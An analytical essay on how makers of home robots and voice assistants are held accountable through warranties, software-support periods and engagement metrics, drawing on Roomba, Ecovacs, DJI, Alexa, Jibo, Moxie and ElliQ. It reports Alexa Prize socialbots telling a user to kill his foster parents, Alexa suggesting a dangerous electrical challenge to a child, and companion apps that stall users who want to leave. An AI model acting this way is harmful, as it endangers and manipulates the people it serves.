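Buyers can't tell from the box how long a robot will last. Michael Spence, in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977), and Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), analysed how a warranty can inform them. Suppose 5% of a reliable maker's robots fail in their second year, compared with 20% of an unreliable maker's. If each replacement costs $200, a second year of warranty costs the reliable maker $10 per robot and the unreliable one $40. If buyers will pay $25 more for a robot with the longer warranty, the reliable maker gains $15 per robot by offering it, while the unreliable maker would lose $15. Only the reliable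 maker offers it, so buyers can take the longer warranty as a sign of reliability.

Grossman also explained that if a seller could cheaply prove or guarantee something good about its product and doesn't, sensible buyers assume the worst. Every seller except the worst therefore has a reason to offer the proof or guarantee.

George Priest's *A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (1981) starts from the fact that the maker and the owner both affect how long a product lasts. The maker chooses the motor, while the owner clears hair from the brushes and decides whether the robot goes near the stairs. Priest argued that a warranty assigns each risk to whichever side can prevent it or insure against it more cheaply. His theory explains exclusions, which are harder to explain if a warranty is only a signal of quality. PhotoRobot's agreement, for example, excludes belts and bearings, whose wear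 depends partly on how hard the customer runs the machine.

Both accounts need some adjustment for robots whose software changes after the sale. An update can leave a robot stuck under a sofa it used to clear easily. If warranties are signals, buyers can learn something from a hardware warranty about the robot as sold, but little about how it will work three years later. A maker that expects to maintain its software well should therefore promise a long period of updates, because keeping that promise would cost a careless rival more.

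Priest's account suggests a similar promise for a different reason. Only the maker can write, test or withdraw an update, so it should carry most of the software risk, and the owner should carry the few risks he controls, such as reusing an old password. One objection is that a maker may not be able to price an open-ended promise, because nobody can predict what attackers will find in five years' time. Customers may also prefer a cheaper robot with a fixed end date for support. Even then, both accounts suggest that the maker should tell buyers the date.

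### Pictures from development Roombas

In 2020, development versions of the Roomba J7 took photographs inside homes, including pictures of a woman on the toilet and of a young child. The images went to Scale AI, whose contractors label AI training data, and workers in Venezuela shared some in private groups on Facebook and Discord. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) recounts the investigation by MIT Technology Review, which obtained 15 of the images.

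iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots. It said these were special test units, and that the paid testers and employees who used them had agreed to send video to the company. Several testers later told MIT Technology Review that they felt misled. According to IBM, the relationship with the contractor ended, and iRobot said it had shared more than 2 million images with Scale AI.

A warranty could not have helped with the leak, since the robots worked as intended and the people using them were not ordinary customers. Reviewers gave no warning either. According to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, the foundation had put the company on its "Best Of" list for privacy year after year, and Consumer Reports had rated its vacuums the most private and secure in 2021. In 2022 the foundation hired a security firm to test a Roomba i3, and the firm found no problems. The firm was testing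 a robot, but the leak happened among the people labelling the pictures.

There is little sign that the photographs did iRobot lasting harm. ElevenFlo attributes the company's decline to cheaper competitors, tariffs, inflation and a failed sale to Amazon, and does not mention the photographs.

### The hacked Ecovacs vacuums

The Ecovacs case is a harder test because the victims were paying customers and the company had been warned. Owners of the Chinese maker's Deebot X2 could watch live video from the robot after entering a password and then a four-digit code. The app prompted for the code, but the company's servers never checked it, so an intruder with the password could bypass it. Researchers told Ecovacs about this in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs*.

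On 24 May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, found a stranger using his X2's camera and remote control. He reset his password and restarted the robot, which soon began shouting racist abuse in front of his son. The AI Incident Database lists similar reports of an X2 that chased a dog in Los Angeles the same day and another in El Paso, Texas, that yelled obscenities five days later until its owner unplugged it.

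Ecovacs investigated at the end of May. It said it had found no evidence that intruders obtained passwords by breaching its systems, and it blamed passwords that owners had reused, according to a statement quoted by Deccan Herald. In August, researchers presented a wider set of flaws at the hacking conference Def Con. Ecovacs first told users not to "worry excessively", PC Gamer reports, but by the end of the month it had agreed to fix the flaws (Paganini, 2024, *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners*). In November, it announced a fix for a Bluetooth flaw (Ecovacs, 2024, *Security Advisory*). It published the notice about the camera code on 17 December, nearly seven months after the attack on Swenson's robot (Ecovacs, 2024, *Security Advisory*).

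The intruders may well have got in with reused passwords, which owners can easily change. But only Ecovacs could make its servers check the code, so by Priest's reasoning the company was responsible for that part of the risk.

The hacks did not visibly hurt Ecovacs' results. Its revenue grew by 6.7% in 2024 and its profit by 31.7%, according to CHEAA, the Chinese appliance industry's association. Quartr's *Ecovacs Robotics (603486) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts profit growth in 2025 at 118%. These figures cover the whole company, including a second brand that sells other appliances, so they could hide lost sales of robots in America. Ecovacs might also have grown faster without the publicity. Still, an executive would find little evidence in these accounts that slow security fixes had cost the company money.

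Swenson has kept his robot in the garage ever since. A company that tracked retention would have counted him as a lost user. Ecovacs already had his money and would lose only what he might have spent on brushes or his next vacuum.

Researchers kept finding flaws. In May 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned in *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that some base stations installed updates without checking that they were genuine. Ecovacs had released fixes for every affected model by July, and CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaws. In December, Ecovacs' *Security Announcement* (2025) disclosed weak permission checks that could have exposed home maps and camera footage. The company now publishes its flaws, and it thanked the researchers by name in its 2024 notices, so the bad publicity may have had some effect.

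### A faster fix at DJI

A comparable flaw became public in February 2026 at DJI, a Chinese company better known for drones. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to help extract the security token that identified him as the robot's owner. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and let him watch their live camera feeds.

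DJI responded within 24 hours of hearing from Azdoufal and had fixed the flaw by 11 February, according to Galaxus. The company first claimed that it had found the flaw itself in January and blocked remote access with a patch in early February, but that patch had not solved the problem. DJI has since promised Azdoufal a $30,000 reward, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

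DJI took days to make its repair and Ecovacs took months, probably because Azdoufal had verified DJI's flaw with journalists at The Verge before he reported it. DJI faced an imminent story about thousands of open cameras, whereas the 2023 warning to Ecovacs concerned a weakness that nobody was yet known to have used. The difficulty of the repair doesn't explain the difference, since both companies could make the crucial change on their own servers. Nor do warranty claims, because the other owners had no way of knowing that anything was wrong.

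Independent testing could create some of that pressure before an attack. ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking* reports that the Korea Consumer Agency found much stronger protection in Samsung and LG vacuums than in Chinese rivals, including better password systems and encryption. It also reports that Chinese brands are selling strongly in Australia because they cost less. Security ratings will not change what makers do if most buyers care more about price.

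### How long the updates last

Even a maker that fixes flaws promptly will eventually stop, and buyers rarely know when. In September and October 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, looked up 184 connected products in 64 categories, including robot vacuums, mops and lawn mowers. Their paper, *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), reports that 163 of the product pages, or 88.6%, did not state how long software support would last.

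The staff also searched Google and found nothing for 124 of the products. Some of the answers they did find were unreliable. One product page offered "lifetime" support, while another page on the same maker's site showed that security updates had stopped in 2021. For another device, Google's AI summary listed three to six months of updates, but that was the battery life.

The staff spent at most three minutes on each product page and did not open linked manuals or warranties, so some makers may have given a date there. They also drew most of the products from lists of recommended models, which may not be typical. The study measured only what makers disclose, and a maker that disclosed no date could still support its products for ten years.

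Even so, the result fits poorly with the signalling account. If buyers took silence as a bad sign, makers with good support would advertise it, and most of these pages would give a date. Presumably few buyers ask about support. The FTC staff suggested that silence might in some cases break American laws on warranties and on deceptive or unfair practices, but their paper did not create a new rule.

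Since April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has required makers of connected consumer products to publish a minimum period, with an end date, during which they will supply security updates. They may extend the period later but not shorten it. The law sets no minimum length, so a maker could comply by publishing a very short period.

From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and to tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. Since September 2026, makers have had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

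For serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Ecovacs, 2.5% of 2024 revenue was about 414 million yuan, roughly half of that year's profit. A fine that large would give a maker a financial reason to fix faults that its customers never see, but it would not help the customers of a maker that had run out of money.

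### iRobot's bankruptcy

iRobot came close to that position. Amazon had agreed to buy it for $1.7 billion in 2022, but the two companies dropped the deal in January 2024 after European regulators signalled their opposition. iRobot's revenue fell by 23% that year. When it filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025, it had about $15 million in cash and owed more than $184 million in secured loans, although it still held 42% of the American market, according to Fortune (2025). Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its robots, had taken over those loans through an affiliate. It became iRobot's sole owner in January 2026 by exchanging about $254 million of debt for shares.

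iRobot's old shareholders got nothing in the bankruptcy, but robot owners kept their service. The court allowed iRobot to spend up to $4.7 million on warranties, refunds and gift cards, and the restructuring plan called for paying ordinary creditors in full. WBUR (2025) reported that iRobot said at the time of the filing that it expected no disruption to its app. The company also told Danish customers that it would honour their warranties. When it left bankruptcy, iRobot (2026) announced a separate American subsidiary with an independent board to protect US customers' data.

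The company is still releasing new robots. It launched five Roombas in the United States in July, according to *iRobot Debuts Five Self-Emptying Roombas, Most Under $1,000* (Davis, 2026), and unveiled another, the Roomba Duo, in September (iRobot, 2026). Picea had a commercial reason to look after existing owners, since a well-known brand is worth much less if its customers' apps stop working. But that reason applies to older models only while their owners seem likely to buy again.

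Owners would have done worse if Picea had broken iRobot up. Their Roombas would still have cleaned, Fortune noted, but without the app or any cloud service. That happened to customers of Neato, a rival that closed in 2023. Its parent company, Vorwerk, kept the servers running until October 2025, according to AppleInsider. iRobot's warranties would also have been worth little. Even the holder of the secured loans recovered only 58.6% of what iRobot owed on them, according to ElevenFlo's figures, so a liquidation would probably have left nothing for owners with broken vacuums.

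## Amazon Echo: a home device judged by use and later spending

In 2014, Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker that people control by talking to the voice assistant Alexa. The Echo is not a robot because it cannot move, but the same Amazon division later built a home robot called Astro. Journalists have obtained internal documents showing that Amazon judged the Echo by how much people used it and what they bought afterwards.

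Dave Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, told Fortune (2016) that Amazon takes a small profit each time the owner of a device buys something, such as an audiobook. A vacuum maker, by contrast, earns most of its money on the day of the sale. Limp said nothing made him happier than seeing someone with a first-generation Kindle, Amazon's e-reader, because Amazon still supported it and the owner could still buy books.

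Unlike a warranty, relying on owners' later spending gives a company a reason to keep old devices working, since a six-year-old e-reader still makes money if its owner buys ten books a year.

### Downstream impact

Amazon measured this later spending with an internal metric called "downstream impact", which gives a product a financial value based on what customers spend at Amazon after they buy it. A team of economists that included a future Nobel laureate developed the metric in 2011, according to *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Kanebridge News. Amazon used it for devices, video, music and its Prime membership programme.

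Suppose Amazon loses $10 on each Echo it sells and credits the speaker with $25 of profit from each buyer over the next few years. It would then count each sale as a $15 gain. But people who buy an Echo are probably keen Amazon customers already and would have spent a good deal without it. If the speaker caused only $5 of the $25, Amazon loses $5 on each sale.

The economists could estimate only a range for the true effect. People familiar with the business told the Journal that the devices team claimed the top of that range when it pitched to senior management.

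Two teams could also count the same money. A household might buy an Echo and a Fire TV Stick, which streams video to a television, and then join Prime. If the Echo and Fire TV teams each claimed $100 of a $139 annual membership, Amazon would credit its devices with $200 from that one payment. The error is likely to be largest for households that own many Amazon devices, which are also most likely to have joined Prime even without the devices.

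The measure worked better for some products. People who buy a Kindle are very likely to buy e-books for it, and more than half of those who buy a Ring doorbell camera pay for a security subscription. Echo owners mostly set alarms and checked the weather, which cost them nothing. Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but declined to say how much they bought or how often. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said these purchases did not produce meaningful revenue.

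Between 2017 and 2021, Amazon lost more than $25 billion on devices, including Kindles, doorbells and Fire TV Sticks as well as the Echo. A former employee who worked on the Echo called downstream impact "the golden thing that kept us all afloat".

Amazon disputes the claim of failure but not the objective. In its full reply, published by GeekWire, the company said that its devices organisation has established numerous profitable businesses and focuses on the value it creates "when customers use our services, not just when they buy our devices". It added that hundreds of millions of Amazon devices are in use and that there is "no greater measure of success". Device use is therefore an objective that Amazon states openly, and readers don't have to infer it from prices. But the Echo doesn't show a company replacing a reliability guarantee with an engagement metric, since Limp was already describing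 this business model two years after the launch.

Downstream impact gives engineers a reason to fix faults that prevent purchases, such as Alexa mishearing a grocery order. Amazon loses nothing directly when a kitchen timer fails to sound, even though timers are among the things people most want from Alexa. That failure affects the measure only if it makes the owner less likely to use Alexa for things that earn money.

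The measure also offers owners less security than Limp's remark about old Kindles suggests, because Amazon can change how it values a device at any time. A customer with a service-level agreement, by contrast, can hold the supplier to it until the contract ends. Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show how a device could make a profit without counting downstream impact. In October 2022 Amazon dropped Glow, a year-old video-calling device that lost money on each sale and did not earn it back through use. Astro, which cost more than $1 billion to develop and was priced at $1,600, lasted longer, but in 2024 Amazon was still selling it only by invitation and had just ended a version for businesses.

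### Owners who stopped using Alexa

Bloomberg reported on another set of internal documents in 2021. According to Thurrott's summary, *Amazon Alexa Has an Engagement Problem*, 15–25% of new Alexa users were no longer active two weeks after receiving a device. About 74% of people with a smart display (a speaker with a screen) used it at least once a week, compared with 56–66% of those with an ordinary speaker. Amazon disputed the report's claim that Alexa's growth was slowing and said customers were using it more.

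Losing users this early gives a company reason to simplify the set-up and fix whatever goes wrong in the first few days, much as returns do for a vacuum maker. But the company can't tell from these figures why people stopped, such as whether Alexa kept mishearing them or they got the speaker as a present and never wanted one.

According to the same documents, Amazon lost an average of $5 per device and spent $4.2 billion on Alexa in 2021. Even 100 million devices sold at that loss would account for only $500 million, so most of the money presumably went on developing and running the service. Inactive owners add little to that expense, since an unused speaker needs almost no computing power. An owner who sets six timers a day and never buys anything may cost Amazon more, so a company that cares about later spending does not necessarily want more use of every kind.

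### The Alexa Prize

Setting a kitchen timer should take as little conversation as possible, but in 2016 Amazon started the Alexa Prize, a competition to build bots that could hold long conversations. Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2017), in *Conversational AI*, describe the first competition, in which sixteen university teams built "socialbots" to talk with people for 20 minutes about topics such as sport, politics and films. Amazon customers could try one by saying "let's chat" to their device. The teams used the customers' ratings and comments to improve their bots during the competition.

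To meet Amazon's ultimate goal, a socialbot had to earn at least 4.0 out of 5 from the judges, who also had to find that at least two-thirds of its conversations stayed coherent and engaging for 20 minutes. The winning team's university would receive a $1 million research grant. The target combined an engagement metric, conversation length, with a judgement of quality. This is sensible because misunderstandings can also prolong a conversation.

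No team had met the goal by the end of the 2021 contest.

| Winner | Average rating from the finals | Average length of conversation in the finals |
|---|---|---|
| Gunrock, University of California, Davis (2018) | 3.1 | 9 minutes 59 seconds |
| Alquist, Czech Technical University (2021) | 3.28 | 14 minutes 14 seconds |

From the first contest to the second, the winning bot's conversations became 43% longer, but its rating rose only 6%. Different people judged the two finals, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that bots can hold people's attention longer without seeming much better to them.

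The finals also made the bots look better than they did in ordinary use. In 2018, three people whom Amazon called "Interactors" talked with the finalists in front of judges. Ordinary customers could stop whenever they liked, and Amazon (2018) reported that more than 10% of their conversations lasted at least ten minutes, which implies that most were shorter than the winner's average in the finals.

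### What the socialbots said

In 2017 a socialbot told a customer to kill his foster parents. *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters investigation, found that other socialbots had talked to users about sex acts and dog defecation, and that one had recited the Wikipedia entry on masturbation.

Most of the teams had programmed their bots to search the internet for something to say. The remark about foster parents came from a post on the discussion site Reddit, which the bot had quoted without its context. A team from Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh had trained its bot on Reddit comments and found that it became nasty. The team added safeguards to steer it away from risky subjects, but the bot still recited the Wikipedia entry. Using more respectable sources than Reddit, such as Wikipedia, would therefore not have been enough.

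Amazon gave the teams tools to filter out profanity and sensitive topics. It also scanned conversation transcripts and shut down offending bots until the teams fixed them. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, occasionally ordered a shutdown himself. The filters couldn't catch everything, and one bot described sex using words such as "deeper", which are harmless in most conversations. "We are mostly reacting at this stage," Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, told Reuters.

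Amazon's metrics gave the teams good reason to avoid such replies, because an offended customer is likely to give a low rating and end the conversation early. The man whose bot mentioned his foster parents wrote a harsh review on Amazon's website. Two of the three finalists in 2018 qualified by having the highest average customer ratings. The average rating in the semifinals rose by 10% that year, to 3.2.

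Rare but terrible events barely change an average rating. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous remark and the customer rates it 1 instead of the usual 3.2. The average falls by about 0.0002 points, less than a thousandth of the roughly 0.3-point improvement in 2018. If dangerous remarks were that common, the finalists' 1.7 million conversations with customers would have included 170 of them. Customers also can't rate a conversation below 1, so a bot that urges someone to commit murder can get the same rating as one that is extremely dull.

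Customers' ratings could not have revealed another failure, because it did not affect their conversations. In July 2018 Amazon discovered that a hacker in China had compromised a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of one bot's conversations, though without the users' names. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with better security.

Amazon stressed that harmful replies were rare given the millions of people who had used the socialbots. But a person familiar with the project told Reuters that the company had accepted the risk of public blunders so that Alexa would improve faster. Amazon had to decide for itself how many bad replies to tolerate, because an average rating could not determine that.

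### The electrical challenge

On 26 December 2021, a 10-year-old girl in the United States asked her family's Echo for a challenge. Her mother, Kristin Livdahl, said the girl had been doing physical challenges from a teacher's YouTube videos. Alexa replied with a dare it had found on the web, to touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, which can cause a severe electric shock or a fire. East Idaho News' *Amazon’s Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket* reproduces the reply, in which Alexa named the source website.

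Livdahl happened to be in earshot and yelled "No, Alexa, no!", according to Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl*. She then posted about it on Twitter. Amazon told the BBC that it had acted swiftly once it learned of the error and had updated Alexa so that it would not recommend the activity again, as Boing Boing's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to electrocute herself* (2021) reports.

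Probably no usage metric would have caught this beforehand. The Echo recognized the request correctly, found a page that matched it and read it aloud. The interaction count would have risen by one, and again if the girl had asked for another challenge. Uptime would also have looked normal, because the device and its servers were working. Retention might have fallen if the family had unplugged the speaker for good, but Amazon could not have noticed one lost household among so many, or learned from it what had gone wrong.

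The mother's shout was the most promising signal. Amazon could count how often people interrupt an answer or say "no" to it, and investigate answers that get this reaction unusually often. That would help with an answer that thousands of people hear, but here only one person interrupted, and only because an adult was in the room. A child listening alone might have found the idea exciting, and Amazon's data would then have looked like that of a satisfied user.

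Amazon would have had a better chance of finding the problem by examining the device's answers. Its staff could have asked for "a challenge" in a few hundred different ways, read the answers and blocked any that were dangerous. Automatic scanning, as in the Alexa Prize, would cost less, but the software would have to flag a sentence about a coin and a plug as dangerous even though it contains no offensive word. Neither method depends on how much people use the device.

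Amazon fixed the fault quickly once it was public, as DJI did with its open cameras. Amazon only had to change an answer. A robot that carried out a bad suggestion itself would leave a parent less time to intervene.

### Alexa+ and Prime

In February 2026 Amazon made Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models, available to everyone in the United States. According to Amazon (2026), full access is free with Prime and otherwise costs $19.99 a month, or about $240 a year. Prime costs $139 a year and also includes free delivery, video and music, so hardly anyone who compared the two would buy Alexa+ alone. Amazon probably chose this price to bring people into Prime and keep them there.

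Jassy's public remarks support this. According to Retail Dive (2026), he told analysts that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at nearly 25% higher rates, and that "everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business". He had earlier objected to downstream impact, but this argument is much the same and has the same weakness, because people who try a new Amazon assistant may already be more inclined to join Prime.

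Executives describe rising use as a success in itself. Moz Thomas, Amazon's director of Prime benefits, said in an interview for Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that tens of millions of members were using Alexa+ and talking to Alexa twice as much as before. He said people usually lose interest in a new technology once the novelty wears off, but interactions with Alexa+ were still growing every week. He expected that all active Prime members would eventually use it in some form. In Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy adds that conversations last longer and cover more topics, and that customers stream 25% more music.

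Thomas explained the increase by saying that Alexa+ gets things done for people, and he may well be right. He said customers used it for recipes five times as often as the old version, which is hard to explain by anything except usefulness. But a conversational assistant would produce more interactions even if it were no more useful, because people reply to its answers and ask follow-up questions. None of these figures measures retention, either. Average use can grow every week even if a fifth of new users drop out within two weeks, as long as those who remain talk more.

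Thomas also said that customers completed three times as many purchases on their devices as with the old Alexa. Voice shopping had been a disappointment, so the increase may still be small, such as from one purchase a year to three for the average owner.

Amazon publishes more impressive figures for Alexa for Shopping, the online store assistant that replaced Rufus. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reports more than 400 million users in twelve months and a 570% rise in interactions over a year. American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't. These figures offer little evidence about devices in the home, and the spending comparison does not show that the assistant caused the difference, since a person choosing a $900 washing machine has more reason to ask questions than one reordering soap.

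### Adverts in the conversation

Amazon had tried adverts on its speakers before, but limited them because they bothered users, according to the Journal's investigation that Kanebridge News reprinted. This is good evidence that a company judged by engagement will sometimes give up revenue to protect it. Adverts bring in money immediately, but irritated owners may talk to the speaker less afterwards, and Amazon evidently thought losing that use mattered more.

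Marketing Dive (2025) reported that Amazon executives were signalling that Alexa+ could eventually carry adverts. In June 2026 Amazon introduced adverts that let people complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for dinner ideas on a Friday night and sees an advert for Papa Johns on the screen of an Echo Show, Amazon's smart display. Alexa suggests a large pepperoni based on the user's favourite toppings from past conversations, then places the order.

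An advert like this is less annoying than one that interrupts the music, and some people will find it useful. But it also makes advice harder to tell from selling, because the assistant that helps her decide what to eat is also showing her a paid suggestion. Spoken recommendations are already persuasive. People choosing something to watch on Fire TV pick Alexa's first result 40% more often with Alexa+ (Rijo, 2026, *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*). Better recommendations could explain the increase, but whatever the cause, it makes the first place more valuable to advertisers. Rijo also reports that Alexa+ is now free on every Fire TV device in the United States, with or without Prime, so Amazon has to earn money from those without Prime in other ways.

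Adverts also give Amazon a reason to prefer longer conversations, which leave more room for selling. Some companion apps try to delay users who want to leave, and plaintiffs in American lawsuits are challenging other designs that hold people's attention. Thomas's account of Alexa+, however, suggests shorter exchanges on the Echo, where he said people made more quick, practical requests than on the Alexa website.

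The more money Amazon already makes from a household, the more the risk of losing it discourages advertising. Suppose a household brings Amazon $30 a year through shopping and music, and adverts would add $6. The adverts are profitable as long as they drive away fewer than one household in six. If 10% leave, Amazon still makes more money than before, even if most of those who stay also dislike the adverts. If each household brought in only $3 a year from other sources, the same adverts would be profitable until two-thirds of households had left.

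## Jibo, Moxie and ElliQ: robots whose product is conversation

An Echo owner who stops talking to Alexa may still shop at Amazon, but smaller companies have made robots that offer little except companionship, including Jibo for families, Moxie for children and ElliQ for older people. Such a robot is useless if nobody wants to talk to it, so its makers try hard to make people fond of it. They also run much of its software on their own servers, and the robot stops talking when the company can't pay for those servers.

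### Jibo says goodbye

Jibo was a foot-tall robot with a round screen for a face. It danced, told jokes and turned its head to greet people who came into the room. Its designers tried to make every part of it lovable, according to The Verge Today.

*Goodnight, Sweet Bot* recounts that the company, also called Jibo, raised $3.7 million on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo and then missed its delivery deadlines. Backers got their robots in September 2017. The list price was $899, nearly $700 more than Amazon was then charging for the Echo. Jibo could not compete at that price despite almost $73 million of venture capital, and in November 2018 it withdrew its business registration and sold its technology to an investment firm, SQN Venture Partners.

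SQN kept the servers running for a while, but updates stopped and the servers began to malfunction. One owner describes this period in Zeus News' *My Jibo Is Dying and It's Breaking My Heart*. The last email he could find from the Jibo team advertised a Prime Day discount, and the company's managers appeared to have told owners nothing for more than six months. In March 2019, owners learned from the robot that the servers would soon be shut down. Jibo thanked them for having it around and then danced, TechYes reports. The message also directed owners to the company's website, most of which no longer worked.

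Christal White, an owner in Texas, had grown tired of Jibo by then. It interrupted her conference calls, and she and her husband were thinking of moving it to an empty guest bedroom. Yet she said her "heart broke" when she heard about the shutdown, according to WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; ‘simulated love is never love’*. An engagement metric would have recorded that White was losing interest, but it could not have shown how much she would mind losing the robot.

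### Moxie's families

Embodied, an American start-up, launched Moxie in 2020 for children of about six to nine. It cost $1,500 at first and later about $800, according to Business Insider's *Parents have to teach kids how to say goodbye to $800 AI* (2024). Embodied marketed the robot to parents, including those of autistic children, as a way for children to practise conversation and handling emotions. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, a former chief technology officer of iRobot, told The Robot Report that Moxie drew on psychology and neurology "to create deeper bonds".

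Embodied, however, intended children to spend only 15 to 20 minutes a day with Moxie at first, after which the robot would act tired and go to sleep, as IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* explains. A company that judged itself by minutes of conversation would be unlikely to build in such a limit. A maker can therefore aim for a strong bond and still limit how long a child plays.

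In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing, because an investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. It expected the robots to stop working within days. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* set out what this meant for families:

- Embodied would give no refunds. If someone bought the company or its assets, it would try to put purchases from the last 30 days first in line, but it guaranteed nothing.
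- Warranties and repairs would end.
- Parents who had bought Moxie on credit would have to take up the remaining payments with the lender.
- Moxie would not work offline, and the parents' app would close too.

Embodied had never promised to keep the service going. Its terms allowed it to end the service at any time without notice, and it described the warning it gave as a courtesy. A published end date for software updates, which British law now requires, would not have helped much, because a company can become insolvent before that date.

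Parents had to explain this to their children, and Embodied supplied a letter to help them. Videos of children crying as they said goodbye spread on social media. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that some parents angrily demanded refunds, while others offered to pay higher subscriptions if that would keep Moxie running. Those offers suggest that the remaining customers were very loyal, but their loyalty could not replace the new investment Embodied needed to survive. A high retention rate therefore gives little protection to people who buy a robot from an unprofitable start-up.

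Moxie's maker said in its closing notice that the robot's cloud services could not be replicated on a local machine. After the backlash, former members of the technical team began to do roughly that, according to Kowatek's *Startup set to brick $800 kids robot is trying to open source*. Their program, OpenMoxie, runs on a home computer and does some of the servers' work. It still offers the robot's daily missions and reading activities but lacks some newer ones, such as Story Maker, according to the instructions in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*.

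Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* said the servers would close by 30 January. Owners had to install a final update before the servers closed, then set up the program without help from the company, which referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. *What Happens When Robots Die*, by Six Degrees of Robotics, argues for end-of-life standards for robots and points out that some families probably missed the deadline or could not manage the installation. Still, a team without an employer produced a partial replacement within weeks. Embodied could presumably have prepared one years earlier, at modest cost, if it had had a reason to.

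### The cost of a stronger bond

Whatever makes a child fonder of a robot tends to keep the family paying, and also makes losing the robot worse for the child. A maker would count only the first effect, because it raises revenue. Suppose a hypothetical companion robot costs $15 a month and 5% of families cancel each month, so the average family stays for 20 months and pays $300. If a new feature that lets the robot remember what the child said yesterday cuts cancellations to 3% a month, the average family stays for about 33 months and pays about $500.

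The feature also makes a shutdown more painful. Suppose the added distress is as bad for the family as losing $300, and there is a 30% chance that the company fails while the child is still attached. The expected extra harm is $90 per family. The company gains $200 in revenue and pays none of the $90, because the harm happens only if it has closed. Even if it were legally liable for the distress, it would have little money left to pay damages.

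The feature may well still be worth having if the child enjoys those extra months. But the maker has no reason to spend even $5 per robot on a fallback like OpenMoxie, though it might remove most of the $90. A business renting a delivery robot faces a smaller version of this problem, since its staff can carry the parcels. A Roomba can still vacuum after its maker shuts down the servers, but Moxie does nothing without a server or OpenMoxie, and a parent can't switch to another brand as easily as they could with a vacuum.

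### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ is a tabletop robot made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It makes small talk, tells jokes, plays music and leads exercises. New York State's Office for the Aging began giving it to socially isolated older people in 2022, and the pilot reached more than 800. The agency had both humane and financial reasons to try it. Fortune (2023) cites an estimate that isolation and loneliness cost Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, $7 billion a year.

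According to the announcement carried by Finger Lakes Daily News, participants interacted with ElliQ more than 30 times a day, six days a week, and over 75% of those interactions related to their social, physical or mental well-being. Fortune reports an average of 33.6 interactions a day. Greg Olsen, the agency's director, said the results were exceeding its expectations.

The best-known figure, which Olsen gave to Fortune, is that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. Headlines misstated this as a 95% reduction in loneliness, as in ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023). Suppose 100 people each score 50 on a loneliness scale, and a year later 95 of them score 48 while the other five still score 50. Then 95% have become less lonely, but average loneliness has fallen by less than 4%. Intuition Robotics (2024) repeated the larger claim on its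 website and explained it by citing the number of daily interactions and the share related to well-being, neither of which measures loneliness.

The agency and the maker ran the pilot together, and both had reason to hope it would succeed. Participants' reports of feeling less lonely also can't show how much of the change came from ElliQ. People recruited because they are isolated will often feel somewhat better a year later whatever they are given, and this pilot began as the pandemic was easing. Some participants may also have been generous in their reports because the robot was free.

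Still, ElliQ plausibly helps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, cite earlier research in which conversations with AI companions made people less lonely, mainly because they felt heard. A robot that talks to someone every day could well have a similar effect, though its size and duration are uncertain.

### When frequent use is a good sign

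Thirty interactions a day may be less companionship than it sounds. The announcement gives the example of Lucinda, a woman in Harlem who does an average of four activities a day with ElliQ, including two stress-reduction exercises and a cognitive game. If she is typical, most interactions are short exchanges, or several of them make up one activity. ElliQ also starts conversations and suggests activities, as Age in Place Tech notes. Intuition Robotics could raise the count by having the robot speak up more often, even if people mostly answered "not now".

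The 75% figure is similarly broad. LeadingAge reports that companionship made up 50% of use and health and wellness 24%. These add up to about three-quarters, so jokes and small talk probably count as improving well-being. They might do so for a lonely person, but counting them that way assumes the benefit that the pilot was supposed to find.

Use is better evidence of benefit when the activity is known to be good for people. If Lucinda exercises with ElliQ once a week and did not exercise before, the log records something close to the benefit. Use is also better evidence when she starts the activity herself and is still doing it a year later, after the novelty has gone.

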